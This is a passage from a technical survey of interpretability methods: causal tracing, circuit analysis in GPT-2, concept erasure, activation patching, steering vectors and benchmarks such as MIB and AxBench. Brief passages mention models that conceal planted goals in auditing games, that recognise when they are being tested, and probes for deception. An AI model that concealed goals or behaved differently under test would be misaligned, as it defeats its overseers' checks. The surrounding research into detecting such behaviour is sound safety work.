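In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the edits might have worked just as well elsewhere. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then edited each fact at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should succeed most where the tracing effect is largest. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the tracing effect and editing success had a slightly negative correlation.

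Those figures overstate the case somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. If so, tracing can correctly identify where a model carries information and still be a poor guide to where an edit works best. Meng and colleagues' account of recall could therefore still be right, but the successful edits are not evidence for it.

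### The indirect-object circuit

Interventions can also show how components work together. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model scored the correct name above the other one in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a component's effect on one chosen target and leaves its other effects alone. The heads they found implement roughly this procedure:

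- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and attend to the first. They signal that the name has appeared before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads move that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

The full account includes 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, the researchers replaced all other heads' outputs with mean activations. The remaining circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's, so it kept 87% of the effect. (They left the MLPs intact, so the circuit is not a complete account of the computation.)

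This score can be misleading. A simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model, partly because it omitted heads that lower the score of the correct name. So Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the circuit, took the same parts out of the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The larger circuit matched the full model better than the simpler one did when they removed heads at random or removed a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the full model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. Other parts of the model can evidently perform some of the same functions.

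If the model relies on detecting repeated names, as this account holds, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When the prompt included an extra sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%.

The name researchers give a head may describe only part of its behaviour. Haklay and colleagues checked a head that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head" in another model's indirect-object circuit. On 150 samples of general text, it attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time.

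### Erasing a property by projection

Patching an entire activation changes everything it encodes. Concept erasure tries to remove one property and leave the rest. The simplest method is to remove the part of the activation that lies along a probe's direction $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

Take the earlier example of two equally common classes with means $(2,1)$ and $(0,1)$, where both coordinates have variance 1 within each class and a correlation of 0.8. Logistic regression gave the direction $w = (1, -0.8)$. For $h = (1.6, 3)$, $w \cdot h = -0.8$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 1.64$, so

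$$h' = (1.6, 3) + 0.488 \times (1, -0.8) \approx (2.09, 2.61)$$

The original probe now gives every activation the same score. However, the class means, now about $(1.27, 1.59)$ and $(0.49, 0.61)$, still differ, and a new linear probe would be right about 68% of the time.

Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) addressed this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until new probes do no better than guessing the most common class. In this example, the second projection removes everything that was left, including the second coordinate, even though that coordinate carries no information about the class on its own.

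LEACE, a method from Belrose and colleagues (2023), is less destructive. They proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess, under the usual loss functions, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. LEACE equalises the means with the smallest possible average change. For two classes, let $\delta$ be the difference between the means, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix:

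$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

In the example, this turns $(1.6, 3)$ into $(2.6, 3)$ and moves both class means to $(1,1)$. The second coordinate stays the same, and the first becomes the value predicted from the second. A nonlinear probe or later layers of the model may still be able to recover a property after LEACE or INLP.

### Amnesic probing

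In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether properties that probes can decode also matter to the model. They erased linguistic properties from BERT's final activations, just before the model converts them into a word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They left the words BERT had to predict visible in its input, and it predicted 94% of them correctly before any intervention.

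| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

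A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet erasing that information did not harm word prediction, so the probe had decoded information that the model did not use for this task. Erasing the coarse part of speech harmed prediction far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the output depends on the erased directions.

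The drop for grammatical dependency is less informative than it looks, because INLP removed almost the whole activation and random removal did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure, but they tested only six properties. The experiment also covers only one point in the network, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not at the end. When the researchers hid the words from BERT, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about a point.

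Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed that erasure based on probes can remove other features along with the target property, yet fail to remove the property completely. A probe trained to predict a property will often also use correlated features, even when the property's own feature would be enough. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the property, the second encodes something the model needs for its task, and the two always agree in the training data, which consists of $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. A probe that separates the classes by the widest margin uses the direction $(1,1)$. Projecting that direction out sends both examples to $(0,0)$, which also removes the feature the model needs. But the projection leaves a new example whose coordinates disagree, such as $(1,-1)$, unchanged, so the property remains.

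Performance may fall after erasure because other information correlated with the erased property was also lost, and it may stay the same because the erasure failed. Elazar and colleagues partly checked for the loss of other information by giving the model the erased labels back and retraining its output layer. Accuracy largely recovered for parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical dependencies.

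### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Replacing a property with a different value is a more precise test than erasing it, because researchers can predict a specific new output instead of general damage. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) used this test on Othello-GPT, the small model whose activations encode which squares are "mine" and "yours". They trained the model only on sequences of moves, then fitted nonlinear probes for the state of each square. To test whether the model uses the board that the probes recovered, they adjusted its activations until a probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour.

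Measured against the legal Othello moves on the altered board, the model's predictions had an average of about 2.7 errors per position without the intervention and about 0.1 with it. The intervention also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, which makes it unlikely that the model was just recalling a similar game. Nanda and colleagues later got comparable results by pushing activations along the directions of their linear "mine" and "yours" probes, which is further evidence that the model uses the board information that probes find.

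### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

Interchange interventions extend this approach from obvious hypotheses, such as a model tracking an Othello board, to any algorithm that researchers can write down. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $s = x + y$ and then $s + z$. Researchers choose a base input, $1 + 2 + 3$, and a source input, $4 + 5 + 6$. In the algorithm, replacing the base's $s = 3$ with the source's $s = 9$ changes the answer from 6 to 12. If some activation in the network represents $s$, then copying it from the source run into the base run should also produce 12.

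The intermediate value may not have an activation to itself. Geiger and colleagues (2023) therefore developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a set of directions that encode it. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of unit length, the intervention is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + UU^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The swap replaces only the part of the activation along the directions given by $U$. Training adjusts $U$, with the network's weights fixed, so that the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. The score is the share of held-out pairs on which the two outputs match.

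An ordinary probe may find a direction that has no effect on the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids this weakness because its training selects directions for their effect. For the same reason, a high score may mean that researchers have found a way to control the network rather than the variable it normally uses.

### Activations the model never produces

Any intervention can put a model in a state that no real input would produce, and the model's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Zhang and Nanda repeated part of the causal tracing experiment with two ways of changing the prompt. When they added noise to the subject's embeddings, the effect of restoring MLP outputs peaked clearly around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the peak was much less prominent. Noise produced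 peaks two to five times as high on this task, regardless of how many adjacent layers they restored at once. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacing tokens gave the sharper peak.

Zhang and Nanda found signs that adding noise to embeddings disrupts the mechanisms under study. One duplicate-token head in GPT-2 small helps with the indirect-object task on ordinary sentences. With noisy embeddings, it largely stopped attending to the repeated name, and patching made the head look harmful. They recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, though they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

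Replacing tokens reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Although each activation then comes from a real run, a patched run combines activations from two prompts, and that combination may never occur naturally. An intervention that produces a specific predicted answer, as in Othello-GPT, is more reassuring than one that only damages performance.

### Backup components

Models can also compensate for an intervention. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little copying began copying the right name to the output. A researcher who ran only the ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

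Heimersheim and Nanda reply that compensation is usually incomplete. They cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that backup components restored about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving 30% for an ablation to detect. In the indirect-object result, however, compensation hid nearly all of the effect. Path patching can help by measuring a head's direct effect on the output while holding later heads' responses fixed. Researchers can also remove the suspected backups along with the original heads, but they have to find the backups first, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

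### Misleading subspace patches

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how a patch along one direction can succeed even if the model doesn't use that direction for the task. Consider an activation with two coordinates. The first is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on some property, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the output but is always 0 on these inputs. Now patch the base $(-1, 0)$ with the source $(1, 0)$ along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between them is $(2, 0)$, and its component along that direction is $(1,1)$, so the patched activation is

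$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1. The first coordinate carried the information about the property and the second affected the output, but the model never connects the two. Swapping the whole activation would not have changed the output. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task.

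Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the part of the direction that can't affect later layers, then patching along what is left. In the example this leaves $(0,1)$, and the effect disappears. Wu and colleagues (2024), including Geiger, object that reasonable explanations can fail this test too, and attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The test may be so strict that failing it isn't enough to reject an explanation. But if patching one direction works and patching the full activation that contains it doesn't, the direction's effect needs a better explanation.

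### Can unrestricted maps fit any algorithm?

DAS uses a linear map to align a network with an algorithm, so it can miss properties that aren't linearly encoded. A more flexible map could capture them, but Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. If different inputs produce different activations, a powerful enough map can assign each activation whatever intermediate values the algorithm requires and convert swapped values back into activations that produce the required output.

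In experiments with flexible nonlinear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect-object task, even though they could not do the task at all.

A sufficiently powerful map can supply the algorithm, just as a sufficiently powerful probe can do the task itself. Requiring the map to be linear prevents this, but the result then depends on the assumption that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. At a minimum, researchers who use a flexible map can fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If that map scores as well, the alignment is no evidence that the trained network learned the algorithm.

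## Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Steering adds $\alpha v$ to the model's activations, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. If the behaviour shifts as predicted, adding the direction is sufficient to change it. A probe can't show this, and erasing the direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction passed both tests, since adding it made refusals more common and removing it made them rarer.

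### Building the vector

Most steering vectors come from contrasting prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used two-option questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" and "no" labelled A and B. The researchers ran each question twice, once ending in the letter for the behaviour they wanted and once in the other letter, and averaged the differences between the activations at that letter:

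$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

This is the difference in means, computed on matched pairs, so whatever the two prompts in a pair share cancels out. The answer letter differs within a pair and doesn't cancel, so each letter has to stand for the behaviour equally often. Otherwise, $v$ will partly encode "A rather than B".

To choose a layer, researchers usually add the vector at each layer in turn and keep the one with the largest effect. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, this was layer 13 of 32. Panickssery and colleagues chose it using the same questions on which they reported their results, which can slightly overstate the effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used separate validation questions and also chose layer 13.

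The steering strength $\alpha$ needs a common scale, because the same value moves activations by different distances when the vectors differ in length. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each vector so that $\alpha = 1$ moves an activation by the average gap between the two classes along that vector's direction. An $\alpha$ of 2 then moves a typical activation well past those of the examples that show the behaviour.

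Even on a good scale, adding a constant ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. If two prompts have components of 0 and 3 along the direction, adding 2 leaves them at 2 and 5. To bring both to the same level $c$, researchers can replace the component, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to unit length:

$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v + c\,\hat v$$

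### A dose-response test

One steered answer proves little, since any large enough disturbance will change a model's output. A dose-response test checks whether the behaviour changes in proportion to the strength:

1. Fix the vector and the layer, then take new prompts.
2. Run each prompt at several strengths, including zero and negative values.
3. At each strength, measure the target behaviour, the quality of the text and some unrelated abilities.
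4. Repeat with random vectors of the same length.

Near zero, the behaviour should increase steadily with $\alpha$, falling below its unsteered level when $\alpha$ is negative. With random vectors, it should stay roughly constant. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any given direction, so adding one shows the effect of the perturbation's size alone.

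Random vectors are a weak control for a steering vector because activations vary along relatively few directions, and a random vector lies mostly outside them. A stronger control is to shuffle the labels, compute the difference in means between the shuffled groups, and rescale it to the steering vector's length. The vector for an unrelated behaviour is another good control.

### Inference-time intervention

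Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, more truthful. They fitted a linear probe to the output of every attention head, using true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best head's probe was right 83.3% of the time, while many others were near chance. They then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes (48 in the main setting), adding to each

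$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the head's "truthful" direction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction.

A model can avoid false answers by always replying "I have no comment", so the main score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. This score rose and then fell as the steering strength $\alpha$ increased, and the researchers tuned $\alpha$ separately for each kind of direction. The last column is the KL divergence between next-token predictions with and without steering, on ordinary web text.

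| Direction | True × informative | Change on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The random direction hardly helped. However, $\sigma$ depends on the direction, so the random vectors may have been shorter than the others. They also disturbed the model much less. The difference in means clearly helped the most, but it also changed ordinary text the most.

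When each method could use 5% of the questions, steering scored 43.5%, putting worked examples in the prompt scored 49.5%, and combining the two scored 51.4%. The benchmark AxBench later also ranked prompting above the steering methods it compared. The directions carried over somewhat to other question sets. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3%.

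### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery and colleagues steered the residual stream instead of selected heads, adding the vector at every position after the user's prompt. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, which here means accepting changes to oneself. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.45 at $\alpha = -1$. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 0.63, 0.60 and 0.56 respectively, so steering in either direction lowered it, which can be seen only by comparing both steered runs with the unsteered one.

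The vectors also affected free-form answers. When the sycophancy vector was added, the 7-billion-parameter model called eating only dessert at every meal a great idea; when the vector was subtracted, it recommended a balanced diet. Large multipliers made the text worse, so the researchers limited the range of multipliers they used.

They report no significant harm to general knowledge, but subtracting the hallucination vector removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. On two-option questions, where guessing gives 0.5, the average probability the model gave the right answer fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.57. Most of the other vectors did less damage.

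### Why the effect can reverse

Tan and colleagues applied the same method to 40 datasets and looked at individual inputs as well as averages. For each input, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a line to this difference against steering strength and called its slope "steerability".

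Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several of them the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. A positive average can hide this. If 60% of inputs have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1, the mean slope is still 0.8.

For a small $\alpha$, the effect on the logit difference $LD$ is

$$LD(h + \alpha v) \approx LD(h) + \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla_h LD$$

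The slope is the dot product of the vector with the gradient at that input. If the rest of the network were linear, the gradient would be the same for every input, and so would the slope. In a real network the gradient varies with the input, so the slope can be positive for some inputs and negative for others.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Although the training pairs were balanced, some vectors worked much better when the desired answer was A, others when it was B, and the effect of many depended on whether it was "Yes" or "No". Correcting a model's general preference for one letter wouldn't fix this, because the size of the vector's effect itself varies with the answer format.

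Steering vectors that worked on the original prompts usually also worked when the system prompt or the user's message changed, though on average less well. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

Some failures can be predicted from the training pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering is more reliable when the pairs' differences point in similar directions and the two classes are well separated. For example, two pairs with differences $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ give the average $v = (1,0)$, as do two pairs that both differ by $(1,0)$. In the first case, each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with $v$, so $v$ describes neither pair well.

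### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) automated the construction of steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy. Given a trait's name and description, a language model writes system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, along with a set of questions. The persona vector is the mean activation over responses that show the trait minus the mean over responses that don't. The researchers used these vectors to steer finished models. They also added a trait's vector during fine-tuning, so that the model would learn less of the trait from the data, and removed the vector afterward.

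Lu and colleagues (January 2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied characters instead of single traits. They had open models play hundreds of roles, averaged the activations for each, and found that the main direction of variation ran from roles resembling the usual helpful assistant to more fantastical ones. Steering away from the assistant end made models readier to take on other identities. To hold a model near its usual character, they intervened only when its component along the axis fell below a threshold $\tau$:

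$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - \hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

This method leaves an activation unchanged if it is already in the normal range, unlike adding a constant vector. Auditors also use steering to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested.

### Comparing interventions during training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also intervened during training. They used preference data, which teach a model to favour one of two responses to the same prompt. These data can also teach unwanted habits if the preferred responses happen to contain more bold text or emoji. If steering already supplies the unwanted style during training, the data should teach the model less of it.

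Researchers tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B with five styles: bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. They got the directions and detectors from difference-in-means vectors, linear probes, attention probes, SAE features and ReFT modules, which are small trained interventions on activations. They also used these tools in other ways, such as subtracting a style's score from the training reward or leaving out tokens that showed the style. These two methods reduced the styles most consistently, but the results depended heavily on which tool supplied the score.

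All the methods affected styles other than the target. A linear probe fitted to one style behaved much like a general formatting detector. SAE features were more specific but removed less of the target style, perhaps because each feature covers only some of the style's uses.

In a second experiment, Bhalla and colleagues drew dose-response curves for a refusal vector before and after training. The curves had the expected S shape, nearly flat at both ends. When they had added the vector to the preferred responses during training, it steered the finished model less well. A vector recomputed from the finished model was also weaker, but by a smaller amount. They suggest that training changed the model in a way that bypassed the intervention. Adding the vector to the rejected responses instead preserved more of its effect.

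### Detecting and steering call for different directions

In the table from Li and colleagues, steering with the probe's weights worked much less well than steering with the difference in means. The earlier two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. The positive class had mean $(2,1)$ and the negative class had mean $(0,1)$, but logistic regression chose the direction $(1,-0.8)$ because the second coordinate helps to predict the noise in the first. Scaling that direction to cover the class gap along it gives the steering vector $(1.22,-0.98)$, which moves the average negative example to $(1.22,0.02)$. Adding the difference in means instead moves it to $(2,1)$, the average positive example.

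If later layers use only the first coordinate, adding the logistic direction produces 61% of the intended change. It also shifts the second coordinate, on which the classes don't differ, which may have other effects. Correcting for noise helps when reading an activation, but there is no reason to include the correction when steering.

Bajwa and Poesio compared three recipes for both purposes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To measure steering, they showed the model transcripts without the behaviour, steered its activations on those transcripts, and asked it whether the behaviour was present. An effect of 0 means the answers didn't change, and 1 means they moved all the way to those for transcripts with the behaviour. The table gives results on out-of-distribution data, with steering at $\alpha = 2$.

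| Recipe | Deception in role-play: AUROC | Steering effect | High stakes: AUROC | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean-pooled | 0.706 | 0.04 | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| Attention probe | 0.657 | 0.21 | 0.755 | 0.68 |
| Difference in means, mean-pooled | 0.654 | 0.35 | 0.737 | 1.34 |

The methods rank in exactly the reverse order for steering as for detection. The comparison is slightly biased towards the difference in means, because the researchers used it to choose the layers. The best layers also differed between the two tasks. For high stakes, they detected at layer 20 but steered at layers 6 to 10, using directions refitted at those layers. The model may already have used the information by a late layer, so changing it there has less effect. Panickssery and colleagues similarly found that their layer-13 vectors lost much of their effect when they added them from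 about layer 17 onwards.

Sycophancy was an exception to the pattern. The attention probe's direction steered it best, although a difference-in-means probe on the last token had detected it best. Mean pooling had hurt detection of sycophancy and probably diluted the other two steering vectors as well. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token direction, so the reversal may be due more to pooling than to the difference between the two methods.

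### From steering to representation

A successful steering experiment may not show that the model represents the concept along $v$, partly because different measures of success can disagree. In the high-stakes experiment, adding the difference in means moved the model's answers about a transcript by more than the full gap. But when the model wrote its own replies, a judge's rating of how seriously they treated the situation rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10, while coherence fell from 6.21 to 3.92. For sycophancy at $\alpha = 1$, the model became less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, while the judge's sycophancy rating of the model's own replies rose to 9.42 out of 10.

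Incoherent output is a sign that steering has pushed activations outside their normal range, as other interventions can. Side effects may mean that the vector represents more than the intended property. For example, a vector for bold text that also changes the use of tables and emoji may represent formatting in general, or several properties that occur together.

Different directions can produce the same clean effect. By the formula above, the effect of a small push on $LD$ depends only on $v \cdot \nabla_h LD$. If the gradient is $(1,0)$, then $(1,0)$, $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ all have the same effect. Testing many inputs with different gradients narrows the choice, but may still leave more than one vector. Some of the vectors that work may act through a pathway that the model never uses for the task, as in Makelov and colleagues' misleading patches.

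The inference is stronger if the component of ordinary, unsteered activations along $v$ predicts the model's behaviour on new prompts, and if removing that component weakens the behaviour more than removing a matched control direction does. If prompts with and without the behaviour differ by a certain amount along $v$, adding that amount should also produce about the natural difference in behaviour, on most individual inputs and with little change to anything else. A vector that works only at several times that amount can still be used to control the model, but the model may represent the concept in some other way.

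## Benchmarks where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary model, so when two methods disagree about which part of an activation represents a city's country, researchers have no right answer to check them against. They instead compare methods on cases where they have fixed part of the answer beforehand.

| Design | What researchers fix in advance | Examples |
|---|---|---|
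| Built networks | The algorithm and the components that carry it out | Tracr, InterpBench |
| Labelled concepts | How the output should change when a concept changes | RAVEL, MIB |
| Downstream tasks | What counts as success at a practical job | AxBench, SAEBench |
| Planted traits | A behaviour or goal that the model conceals | Auditing games |

### Networks that run a known algorithm

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a short program, such as one that counts how often each token appears in the input, into the weights of a transformer. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so researchers know what every attention head and MLP computes. But these weights look very different from trained ones, and by default the variables are not in superposition.

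InterpBench (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is more realistic because its small transformers learned their weights by gradient descent. The training loss was based on interchange interventions. Swapping the activation of a component in the intended circuit for its value on another input had to change the output as the algorithm predicts, and swapping the activation of any other component had to leave the output unchanged. The second requirement makes the right answer unambiguous, but it also discourages backup components outside the circuit, like those that compensated when Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2's name-mover heads. A method that does well on these networks may therefore do poorly on a model that has such backups.

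### Finding circuits in MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared circuit-finding methods on an InterpBench-style network and four ordinary models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

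On the built network, each method scores every edge, meaning every connection between two components, and the AUROC shows how well the scores separate true circuit edges from the rest. On the ordinary models there is no known circuit, so the researchers measured how well a proposed circuit $C$ reproduces the full model $N$. They replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from a different prompt, recorded the logit difference $m$, and computed

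$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. They did this for circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges, and plotted $f$ against size. One measure, CPR, is the area under that curve, so higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out heads that lower the right answer's score. CPR rewards this, whereas CMD penalises it. For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 0 in the empty circuit and 5 in the proposed circuit, then $f = 1.25$, which CMD penalises as much as an $f$ of 0.75.

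| Method | Built network, AUROC | Indirect object, GPT-2, CMD | Indirect object, Qwen, CMD | Easy science questions, Llama, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

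Integrated gradients did best on average. This method averages the gradient at several points between the two runs, which helps where a single gradient is misleading. In the earlier example, the logit difference was $\max(0, a-1)$ and $a$ went from 0 to 3. The gradient at 0 is 0, so using it alone gave an estimated effect of 0. The gradients at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6, so the estimate is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, close to the true effect of 2.

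Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 but scored worse than random edges on the built network. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because it tests each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. Too few examples can't fully explain the AUROC of 0.28, since noise should pull it towards 0.5. Selecting whole components scored badly partly because each component is counted as including all of its outgoing edges.

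Rankings also change with the measure. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Averaging several methods' edge scores gave the strongest CPR results, while dropping edges whose effect changed sign between samples gave especially good CMD results. On Llama's multiple-choice questions, a whole-component method had the highest listed CPR (1.87), but its CMD was far worse than that of ordinary edge attribution (0.33 versus 0.09). The choice of method should therefore depend on whether the goal is to find the parts that help a model answer correctly or to explain everything it does, including its mistakes.

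### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity. Suppose researchers copy the values of the features that a method identifies as "country" from a run about Tokyo into a run about Paris. The model should then complete "Paris is in the country of" with "Japan" but still place Paris in Europe.

MIB's second track uses RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities, along with variables from the other tasks. The score is the share of interventions after which the model gives the predicted answer. The answer should change in half of the RAVEL prompts and stay the same in the other half, so an intervention that changes every attribute and one that changes nothing both score about 50%.

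The methods divide up the activation differently. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions. The others start from fixed units (raw coordinates, principal components or SAE features) and train a mask that selects which ones to swap. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| Units swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Position of the right choice | Carried digit in addition |
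|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| Raw coordinates | 68 | 53 | 58 | 66 | 47 |
| SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
| Principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 53 | 37 |
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 35 |

DAS has an advantage because it trains its directions to maximise the score that MIB reports. Mueller and colleagues treat it as a ceiling against which to compare units found without labels. Even so, it averages only 58% on country, and 64% at its best layer.

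SAE features did no better than "neurons", a word Mueller and colleagues use for any coordinate of a hidden vector. Most of these tests were on the residual stream, so the result provides little evidence for or against Cammarata's claim that MLP neurons are readable.

The low scores on the carried digit are hard to interpret because labelling a concept doesn't establish that the model uses it. Mueller and colleagues assumed that the model adds as people do on paper, by carrying a one. If it adds another way, there is no carried digit to find, and even a perfect method would fail. Gemma's results were at chance, possibly because it reads each digit as a separate token. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the digit might be represented nonlinearly.

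In the competition, two nonlinear extensions of DAS raised the average on Llama's country questions from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can learn the variable itself, as Sutter and colleagues had proved in general. The simpler extension did as well as the one with an extra MLP, so the gain doesn't seem to require much flexibility.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

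MIB compares methods meant to explain a model, while *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests which methods are useful. It uses 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features and two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B.

For each concept, the supervised methods could use 144 examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that expressed the concept. The detection test also included hard negatives, such as texts that use a related word in another sense.

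For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method was used to steer the answer toward the concept. A language-model judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5$, and a zero on any of them gives zero. The researchers chose each method's steering strength using half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. The table shows averages over the four model layers.

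| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuned edits to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning of small added matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
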